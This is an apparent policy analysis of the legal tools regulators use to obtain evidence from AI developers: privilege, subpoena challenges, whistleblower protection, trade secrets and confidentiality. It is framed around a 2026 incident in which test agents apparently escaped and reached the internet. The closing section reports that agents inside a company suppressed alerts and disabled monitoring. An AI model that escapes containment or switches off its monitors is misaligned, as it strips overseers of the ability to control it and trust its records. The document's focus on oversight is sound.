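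American judges ask much the same question and often settle it by reading the document privately. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California, authors suing Meta over its AI models challenged all the redactions in an internal document. In September 2025 a magistrate judge read it and ordered Meta to produce it again, although he didn't accept their argument that a crime or fraud had removed the privilege. Investigators should ask for this kind of review when a company blacks out most of the minutes, because the company's own lawyers initially decided what to redact.

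### Incident reviews

In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered the board to hand over a report on a collision between locomotives to the widow of a train driver who had died in it, who was suing the board. Two of the board's officers had written the report two days after the collision, under a heading that described it as information for the board's solicitor. The board wanted it for its lawyers but also to find out what had gone wrong and make the railway safer. The judges held that the board could withhold the report only if its dominant purpose was preparing for litigation, and that, despite the heading, this purpose ranked no higher than safety.

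Engineers at an AI developer normally write a review after an agent escapes so that they can close the gap before the next test. An inspector could demand that review even if every page were marked "privileged". In the HSE's example, an engineer's report is privileged if the company obtained it to decide whether to fight a case, but not if the company wrote it simply because there had been an incident or to prevent another. The HSE also warns inspectors not to rely on an employer's promise to have equipment examined, since the resulting report may be privileged. An inspector at an AI developer should therefore preserve the test environment and have someone independent examine it, even if the company promises a good review of its own.

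Reviews commissioned by lawyers have been much better protected in Britain since the Court of Appeal's decision in *SFO v. ENRC* (2018). ENRC, a mining company, had hired lawyers to investigate a whistleblower's allegations of corruption. The lawyers interviewed staff, and forensic accountants reviewed the company's books. The Serious Fraud Office later demanded the material, and the High Court ruled that most of it wasn't privileged. The Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution when the work began. According to Doris, Harber-Kelly and colleagues in *Court Of Appeal In London Overturns Widely Criticised High Court Judgment*, the ruling protected all of the lawyers' interviews and the accountants' review. The judges thought advice on avoiding or settling a prosecution deserved the same protection as advice on fighting one. They also thought it was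 in the public interest for companies to be able to investigate a whistleblower's claims, without losing privilege, before going to the authorities.

Under that reasoning, an AI developer could withhold much from an inspector if lawyers directed the review and litigation was a real prospect. The developer would still need to show that the review's main purpose wasn't to repair its test environment, which may be difficult if its engineers started closing gaps as soon as they received the results.

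American courts have looked closely at that difficulty in data breach cases, which resemble the July intrusion more than a mining company's payments do. In 2019 Capital One, a bank, disclosed that a hacker had obtained the data of about 106 million people. Its law firm engaged the security company Mandiant to write a report on the causes. But the bank had already been paying Mandiant for the same kind of work, the new terms were almost identical, and about fifty employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant received the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, because it decided that the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar one even without litigation.

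After criminals stole the card details of the retailer Target's customers, the company ran two investigations. One was to satisfy the card companies, and in the other a separate team informed Target's lawyers. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the lawyers' material from disclosure. An AI developer could likewise keep a short legal analysis separate from its technical report. That seems a fair compromise, because the investigator gets a full account of the fault and the company can still consult its lawyers about its liability. A developer that has only one report, and shares it with engineers, executives and outside evaluators, will probably have to give it to the government as well.

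### Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers

Privilege can also fail because of what the lawyers advised. The leading recent example is *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a D.C. Superior Court case in which the District's attorney general is suing Meta under a consumer-protection law over harm to young users. The dispute concerned four documents from November 2022 to July 2023 in which Meta researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. According to the October 2025 order, the lawyers wanted researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use those findings. They also tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

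The judge, Yvonne Williams, assumed that the documents were privileged. She rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up the privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research, since he hadn't disclosed any legal advice. By the same reasoning, OpenAI wouldn't give up privilege over its lawyers' advice on testing by publishing blog posts about its tests. But she applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses privilege over advice that it uses to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in the District extend this exception to other misconduct that undermines the legal process. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability in related lawsuits, but expressly left open whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to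 block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court had the employees' sworn statements, which Judge Williams refused to consider, according to the brief. It found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise on the direction, wording and publication of research as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

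In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to overturn Judge Williams's ruling. Meta had asked for an exceptional remedy that requires a clear and indisputable error, so the denial did not endorse her view. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as seeing no "adequate basis" for that remedy.

The Californian rule is better. Lawyers routinely tell staff not to speculate about fault in writing, and if that counted as obscuring liability, very little advice on avoiding lawsuits would be protected. The rule also leaves investigators with the evidence they most need, the research as it stood before the lawyers changed it. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce further versions of a disputed slide deck but refused to let state attorneys general see the lawyers' communications, according to the Daily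 Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Alabama's demand for every version of each document would work the same way. If someone deleted the sentence "agents may be able to reach the internet" from a draft safety report, the state could find the deletion by comparing versions, without the lawyer's email about it.

Comparing drafts doesn't help when a test never took place. If a lawyer persuaded a developer not to test whether its agents could escape, there would be no earlier draft to compare, and the investigator would have to rely on staff who remembered that the test had been proposed.

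### Should companies' self-criticism be protected?

Engineers write more honestly about a mistake if they don't expect to hear their words in court. For that reason, some American lawyers argue for a separate privilege that would protect candid self-criticism even if no lawyer took part. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge refused to give a patient's family the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed deaths at the hospital. He thought doctors would stop criticising one another's work if the minutes could be used in a malpractice case.

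The self-critical analysis privilege, which companies invoke to keep candid internal reviews confidential, is unlikely to stop government investigators. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a credit-reporting company tried to withhold an internal study from the FTC. The federal appeals court in Washington observed that courts had uniformly refused the privilege when a government agency sought the documents, whatever might apply between private parties. Companies have trouble relying on the privilege even against private parties. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that routine safety reviews from before an accident aren't privileged, because companies have plenty of other reasons to hold them. The minutes of an AI developer's safety meetings look very similar to those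 the seaman requested.

Some agencies choose not to request companies' internal audits routinely. The Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't read a manufacturer's internal quality audits during routine inspections. It may ask the company to certify that it carried out the audits and corrected what they found, and it can still demand the audits in litigation or when it is inspecting for a specific reason. Since 2000, OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has had a policy of not routinely requesting voluntary self-audits at the start of an inspection and not using them to look for hazards. It may request one if it has independent grounds to think a particular hazard exists. It also doesn't treat an audit as evidence of a wilful violation if the employer was correcting the problem in good faith.

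These policies are sensible, but an attorney general can't easily copy them. The FDA can leave an audit unread because its inspectors can walk through the factory and see the dirty equipment. A state investigator who gave up access to OpenAI's internal reviews would have no factory to inspect and might have only press releases to rely on. The case for not demanding internal reviews is also weaker after a serious incident, when the public most needs to know what the company understood beforehand.

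The argument about candour still has some force. An engineer whose blunt message has been quoted in a complaint will probably raise her next concern by phone, and the company will lose a written warning. It is unclear how often this happens, and the companies that predict it have an interest in keeping their discussions private. Privilege would also most benefit the companies whose reviews found the worst problems. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers a reasonable compromise for hospitals. It protects the analyses of errors that they send to specialist safety organisations but leaves the underlying medical records available. A similar law for AI developers could protect engineers' opinions about why an agent escaped, while leaving logs, transcripts and managers' decisions open to investigators.

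### Staff who raised concerns

Request 8 in the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands the name, home or business address, telephone number and email address of each staff member who has raised concerns about model testing. Request 9 demands all documents about those concerns.

Alabama has asked OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics. They are probably the best witnesses in the company, and evidence that managers ignored them would help to show that OpenAI knew about the risk. But someone in the legal department has to search for them, and managers may learn for the first time who made a complaint. None of the people on the list has agreed to speak to Alabama, and the subpoena's instructions don't warn OpenAI against punishing them.

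The requests are also poorly aimed. At a company that employs people to look for faults in its models, raising concerns about testing is part of the job, so the list of people who have done so could run to hundreds of names. Request 9 could also miss anonymous complaints, because it covers only concerns raised by people whom OpenAI has named. Request 14, which includes concerns about missing safety procedures, would cover some of these complaints.

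An inspector can interview twenty people in private, one after another, which makes it hard for managers to tell which of them had complained. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lets its inspectors delay giving witnesses copies of their statements if this might interfere with the course of justice, for example because a witness would pass the copy to a suspect. It is a crime to harm a witness for assisting a criminal investigation, and the harm can be financial, so dismissing an engineer in revenge could be an offence. However, in a prosecution the company's lawyers will normally see the statement.

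California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These protections apply if the employee reasonably believes that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give people who use it monthly updates.

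The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors may not qualify, and neither may a network engineer who notices that the test machines can reach the internet. The engineer may have better protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that covers employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, or who testify about one to a public body. It also covers employees whose company punishes them because it thinks they might disclose something, which is close to the position of someone on Alabama's list.

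Neither law requires employees to talk, and those with good salaries and valuable shares have reasons to stay quiet. Section 20(2)(j) avoids this problem by letting inspectors compel answers. American investigators could come closer to that power by first asking for the complaints with the writers' names replaced by codes, and then for the names of those they want to question under oath. Alabama could still agree to this arrangement with OpenAI, and it could publish a telephone number for anyone who would rather call the state first.

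## Challenging a demand and protecting what is handed over

British law punishes refusing to comply with a demand, so an engineer in London who refused to answer an inspector would commit an offence. American officials usually have to win a court order first and can punish a company only for disobeying that order. If OpenAI refused to name the staff who had raised concerns, for example, Alabama would have to persuade a judge to order it to. A company that wrongly believes it can refuse therefore risks more in Britain.

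### Refusing a British inspector

Section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lists the offences. The maximum penalties in England and Wales are:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an inspector's requirement under section 20 | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Preventing someone else from answering an inspector | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
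| Intentionally obstructing an inspector | Six months in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Ignoring a section 27 notice from the HSE | An unlimited fine |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |

Prosecutors can charge people as well as companies. If a manager told an engineer to say nothing and she obeyed, both could face prosecution. But a conviction may come a year or more after the refusal, and a fine doesn't get the inspector the documents. Under section 42, a court that convicts a company can also order it to put the matter right, which would presumably include handing over the documents.

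A company can appeal to an employment tribunal if an inspector orders it to stop an activity, but the Act provides no such appeal against a demand for documents or answers. To challenge a demand, the company would have to apply to the High Court for judicial review, promptly and in any case within three months. The judges would consider whether the inspector had the legal power to make the demand, used it reasonably and acted fairly. They wouldn't decide whether they would have made the same demand. A developer could argue, for example, that a test from which an agent escaped posed no risk to anyone's health, so the inspector had no power to ask about it.

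Applying for judicial review doesn't suspend the demand, so the developer would also need the court to put it on hold or the inspector to agree to wait. It could instead refuse and argue at its criminal trial that the demand was unlawful, but it would be convicted if it lost. KBR chose judicial review when the Serious Fraud Office demanded its documents in July 2017, and won in the Supreme Court in February 2021. A developer with a good argument would be wise to seek judicial review too, and to preserve the records in the meantime.

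### Contesting an American demand

A company that objects to an FTC demand can petition the Commission itself to limit or quash it. The petition is due within 20 days after the company receives the demand, or by the response date if that is earlier, though senior staff can extend the deadline.

The petition can't exceed 5,000 words or raise objections that the company didn't discuss with FTC staff at their compulsory meeting. While the petition is pending, the company doesn't have to comply with the parts of the demand it is contesting. Under its rules, the Commission has 40 days to decide. It seldom grants these petitions, as might be expected when one of its own members signed the demand. It also normally publishes both the petition and its ruling, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file one.

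If the FTC has to go to court to enforce a demand, the judge usually decides from written arguments and perhaps a short hearing, without a trial. The judge may refuse to consider objections from a company that never petitioned the Commission. Both state and federal courts can impose daily fines on a company that disobeys their orders. In April 2022, a New York judge held Donald Trump in contempt for failing to comply with the state attorney general's subpoena about his business and fined him $10,000 a day, and Trump paid $110,000.

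The lack of an immediate penalty doesn't give a company permission to delete files. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Procedures for challenging a demand vary by state. In Texas, a company can ask a court to set aside a consumer-protection demand within 20 days of receiving it, or before the response date if that comes first. In New York, the recipient of a consumer-protection subpoena must ask the attorney general to withdraw or change it before going to court. In California, a company can wait to object until the attorney general asks a court to enforce the subpoena. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office does not state a penalty for refusing or a procedure for contesting it.

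### How long enforcement can take

A dispute between Massachusetts and Exxon Mobil shows how a company can delay a state investigation. In April 2016 the state's attorney general, Maura Healey, sent Exxon a civil investigative demand under a consumer-protection law to find out what the company had known about climate change and whether it had misled consumers and investors. Exxon asked a Massachusetts court to set the demand aside and also sued Healey in Texas, accusing her of political bias.

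The Massachusetts judge ordered Exxon to comply in January 2017, and the state's highest court upheld that order in April 2018. In January 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, ending a challenge that had lasted almost three years. Massachusetts sued Exxon in October 2019.

One of Exxon's main arguments was that a Massachusetts court had no jurisdiction over it, since it was based in Texas and incorporated in New Jersey. The state's highest court rejected this because Exxon supplied and controlled the advertising of hundreds of petrol stations in the state. OpenAI could make the same argument against Alabama. Alabama could point to ChatGPT's customers in the state, but it would have to explain what they had to do with a hacking test of an unreleased model. The link would be stronger for questions about safety promises OpenAI made to those customers.

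By the end of a three-year dispute over a demand, the company may have stopped using the model, and some of the engineers will have left. An investigator can reduce the damage by getting the company to agree at the start to keep the logs, model versions and test environment until the dispute ends. A court can also order the company to hand over the uncontested files while it disputes the others.

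### What AI companies did in 2026

As of mid-November, no AI company appears to have publicly tried to quash any of the 2026 demands. A petition in a state court could go unnoticed, and FTC staff may have extended the deadlines for OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI instead seems to have supplied some material and kept talking to the state. Katherine Robertson, chief counsel to Alabama's attorney general, discussed the subpoena on CBS News on 16 September, two days after the deadline (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*, Yellowhammer News). She said her office had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". The state wanted to know what had happened and how the company planned to fix it before deciding whether to take further legal action.

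This approach has advantages for the company over a formal challenge. The company avoids a public ruling that other states could cite, and it can negotiate the scope of the request while seeming cooperative. A state also has reason to avoid court, since a judge might narrow the demand. But a state that accepts partial answers for too long may end up suing with few internal records, as California did. Setting a firm deadline for the most important files, and going to court if the company misses it, would prevent that.

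### The test judges apply

If a dispute reaches court, an American judge will usually apply a test from two Supreme Court cases. In the first, *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the official who enforced the federal minimum-wage law had subpoenaed records from newspaper publishers. The publishers argued that he first had to show that the law covered them, but the Court held that he could demand the records to find out. It required only that Congress had authorised the inquiry, that the records were relevant and that the request wasn't too vague or broad.

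In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier ruling against price-fixing. The Court restated the test for such demands in the form lawyers still use. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be "not too indefinite" and the information must be "reasonably relevant". The Court also warned that a demand could be unlawful if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to the subject of the inquiry.

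In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington said that companies must expect some burden from an investigation. To defeat a demand on that ground, they have to show that complying would seriously disrupt their normal business, which is difficult for a company as large as OpenAI.

A demand for all records of one incident would probably survive a challenge. The event and its date make clear what the investigator wants, and the company will already have collected much of the material for its own review. An AI developer's best objection would be that consumer law doesn't cover an internal test, but the newspaper publishers made much the same argument about wage law and lost. A judge would probably wait to decide that question until the state sued, unless the law plainly didn't apply. The judge might still let the company leave out logs from computers that played no part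 in the incident.

If a company challenged a demand for all evaluations of one model, a judge would probably order it to produce the safety tests and let the investigator request others later. The investigator should define "evaluation", because staff may run hundreds of informal checks that nobody would call a test. The main difficulty is relevance. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the FTC is asking whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, including unauthorised actions during testing. Tests of hacking, deception and the model's filters are clearly relevant to that question, but a test of Portuguese translation is not, unless the company misled customers about the result.

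A company can exaggerate the burden of producing evaluations more easily than the burden of producing email. Lawyers normally check emails for legal advice before releasing them, which is slow and expensive. Most test transcripts contain no legal advice, so the company can copy them in bulk, though it may first need to remove working attack code or personal data.

A demand for five years of safety messages would probably fail as written, because "safety" at an AI company could refer to escaped agents, suicidal users, election misinformation or workplace hazards. Five years isn't necessarily too long. Some of the Massachusetts requests to Exxon went back to 1976, and the courts accepted this because the state was investigating what the company had known and when. Five years is also the usual time limit for federal civil penalties.

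The volume of messages is a bigger problem. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a private lawsuit in which the files of just two employees totaled about 800 gigabytes. At that rate, the files of 30 employees would total 12 terabytes. In June 2026, a federal court in California let LinkedIn narrow the files with search terms before using AI to review the rest, because using AI on everything would have been a substantial burden. The article suggests that companies cite the ruling when negotiating with government investigators, but notes that they have fewer procedural protections there than in a lawsuit.

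The investigator could make the demand for messages much stronger by naming the teams that design and supervise agent tests and asking for their messages about agents reaching outside systems, ignoring instructions or evading monitoring. A court would probably enforce that demand for the whole five years. If the answers showed that a concern had gone to senior managers, the investigator could then ask for the managers' messages.

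### Free speech as a ground for refusal

Even a narrow and relevant demand can be unlawful if an official uses it to punish someone for speaking. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that Elon Musk's social network X had shown ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued Media Matters, and the same day the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a fraud investigation of the group. He then demanded its internal documents under the state's deceptive-practices law.

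Media Matters sued Paxton in a federal court in Washington, which blocked the demand in April 2024. The appeals court upheld that decision in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). Media Matters had shown that Paxton was probably retaliating for its reporting and that the demand had made its journalists more cautious. It didn't have to wait for Paxton to ask a judge to enforce the demand, because the harm had already begun. In August 2025 another federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters for similar reasons.

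An AI developer would struggle to make the same case over the July 2026 intrusion. Investigators were responding to a break-in, and checking whether a company's safety claims are true isn't retaliation for making them. OpenAI's lawyers might quote a remark by Robertson, who was then the Republican candidate for Alabama attorney general. According to Knowles, she dismissed technology executives' calls for more regulation as "CYA", slang for protecting oneself from blame. Calling for regulation is protected speech, but she made the remark almost four weeks after issuing the subpoena, so it's weak evidence of why she issued it. Officials who want their demands to survive a challenge should still avoid commenting on a company's politics.

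The Supreme Court made it easier to bring such cases in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers* (2026). In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a Christian non-profit that runs pregnancy centres in the state and opposes abortion, for information that would identify many of its donors. Lower federal courts said the group had sued too early, because the subpoena had no force until a state judge enforced it. The Supreme Court held that the demand for donors' details had already harmed the group's freedom of association, so it could sue in federal court. The Court didn't decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

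The decision does little for OpenAI, whose investors would probably stay even if a state learned their names. It matters more to non-profit evaluators such as METR. If the FTC asked METR who funds it, donors who wanted to stay anonymous might stop giving, and METR could immediately ask a federal court to intervene. The agency could avoid the dispute by asking only about funding from the companies under investigation, which bears directly on METR's independence.

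Companies also object that disclosure rules force them to speak. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes a lawsuit that xAI, Musk's AI company, brought in April 2026 against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued, among other things, that the law compelled it to make statements about how it reduces bias. Colorado later repealed the law and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules for 2027, according to Frankel (2026) in *AI Reporter*, so the case offers little guidance. The argument would be weaker against a subpoena, because the company would be producing an existing test log in private rather than publishing a message the state has chosen. It is strongest against written questions that call for opinions, such as whether a model is biased, rather than facts, such as which safeguards were switched on.

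### Trade secrets

A company can't usually refuse a demand just because the documents contain trade secrets. American law gives trade secrets less protection than it gives legal advice, and judges normally expect investigators to keep them confidential. Section 20 of the British Act has no exception for trade secrets either.

Trade secrets can still limit how much a company hands over and in what form. An AI developer's evaluation records may include training methods, unpublished technical details and customers' names. The developer could black out parts irrelevant to the investigation, or let investigators read the most sensitive files at its office without taking copies. It has a particularly strong case for excluding model weights from a demand because they could be stolen.

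Test questions need special protection. If a developer's unpublished hacking tasks leaked, other companies could train their models on them, and the tests would no longer measure anything useful. Some of the tasks may belong to outside evaluators, who would lose years of work. An investigator who only wants to know whether the scoring was honest could read the questions at the developer's office and take away only the list of attempts, the settings and the scores.

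The developer has to explain in detail how disclosure would harm it. Stamping every page "trade secret" doesn't help, because the judge can't tell which pages matter. The News International's *Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI law, says rules restrict chatbot speech* mentions that xAI had also sued California, claiming that the state's transparency laws forced companies to reveal sensitive data. That objection is more serious when a law makes a company publish its secrets than when an official agrees to keep them confidential.

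In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that a company may be entitled to compensation if the government discloses data it had explicitly promised to keep secret. Companies should therefore ask for a written promise of confidentiality before handing anything over, and investigators should avoid promising more than their public-records laws allow.

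### Who else can see the material

Section 28 of the British Act forbids inspectors from disclosing what they learn through section 20, including trade secrets, except as part of their job, for legal proceedings or with consent. An inspector who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to two years. But section 28 also requires inspectors to give workers factual information about the premises, and about any action the inspectors are taking, when workers need it to stay informed about their safety. Inspectors must give the employer the same information.

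Journalists and campaigners may also ask for the material under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 28 no longer automatically blocks such requests, because ministers relaxed it in 2004. A developer would therefore depend on the exemptions for investigations, confidential information and commercial interests. For some of these, the authority must consider whether the public interest favours disclosure, so it might release a short inspection report on an escaped agent while withholding the logs.

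Section 57b–2 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code restricts what the FTC can do with material from its demands. The public can't obtain this material under the Freedom of Information Act, nor can it obtain documents that a company hands over voluntarily to avoid a formal demand. FTC employees who leak information can face up to a year in prison. The FTC can share the material with other federal agencies, state officials and some foreign law enforcement agencies if they certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. It must also give congressional committees information they request, though it has to notify the company if the company had marked that information confidential. A committee could then make the information public.

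State protections vary more. California's public-records law exempts the attorney general's investigation files. An official there who improperly reveals a company's private business information commits a crime and can no longer act for the department. In Texas, officials generally need the company's consent or a court order to show outsiders what it produced under a consumer-protection demand. In New York, a company can mark trade secrets when it submits them, and the agency must warn the company before releasing them. The Alabama Attorney General's Office did not promise confidentiality in its subpoena to OpenAI, so the company had good reason to seek that promise before sending anything sensitive.

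These differences matter most when states work together. If New York shared OpenAI's answers to the June 2026 subpoena with every member of its coalition, as many as 42 public-records laws could apply to the same document. States usually sign an agreement to keep shared material confidential, but an agreement can't override a state's own law. Before each office receives a copy, OpenAI could ask it to say in writing which exemption it would rely on.

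Sharing can also turn material from a civil inquiry into evidence for a criminal one. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had been investigating since April whether ChatGPT played a criminal role in a mass shooting at Florida State University. A company that answers a consumer-protection demand from one state should therefore assume that prosecutors in another may read the answer, and employees should consider this before giving sworn testimony.

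The EU's rules are stricter about how much officials may collect. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. These rules suit hacking transcripts, because the risk of a leak grows the longer a government stores them. The Commission can still exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

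### Using the material in court

Confidentiality rules rarely prevent officials from using collected material in a lawsuit or prosecution. In the United States, court files are normally public, so a document kept confidential during the investigation can become public when a state attaches it to a motion or shows it to a jury. The company can ask the judge to seal particular pages, but it must give specific reasons. Judges are more likely to seal a list of unpublished test questions than an embarrassing email.

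Investigators also have to show that a document is genuine. Federal courts accept a written certificate from a qualified person for many computer records. The digital fingerprints and sworn affidavit that Alabama required would make it difficult for OpenAI to dispute that the documents are genuine.

An engineer's message may be harder to use in California's lawsuit than in federal court. Federal rules generally let a party use an employee's statements about their work as evidence against the employer. California's narrower rules usually require that the company had authorised the employee to speak for it, so statements by senior staff are easier to use. If an engineer wrote in June that agents could reach the internet, the state might not be able to use her message alone to prove that they could. It could still use the message to show that the company had been warned, which is what California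 most needs for its claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

California can also use OpenAI's own publications, which it didn't need a subpoena to obtain. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has described it as a "warning shot". A judge could accept the phrase as evidence of what OpenAI thought after the attack, but it is weak evidence of what the company expected beforehand. The state will need internal records from before July to prove what OpenAI expected.

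The logs may be less reliable than they look. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can switch off an alarm, a log with no alarms doesn't prove that nothing went wrong. That could also weaken OpenAI's defence if it relied on a clean log. Both sides would need records that the agents couldn't alter, such as the cloud provider's network logs or Hugging Face's account of when the intruders arrived.
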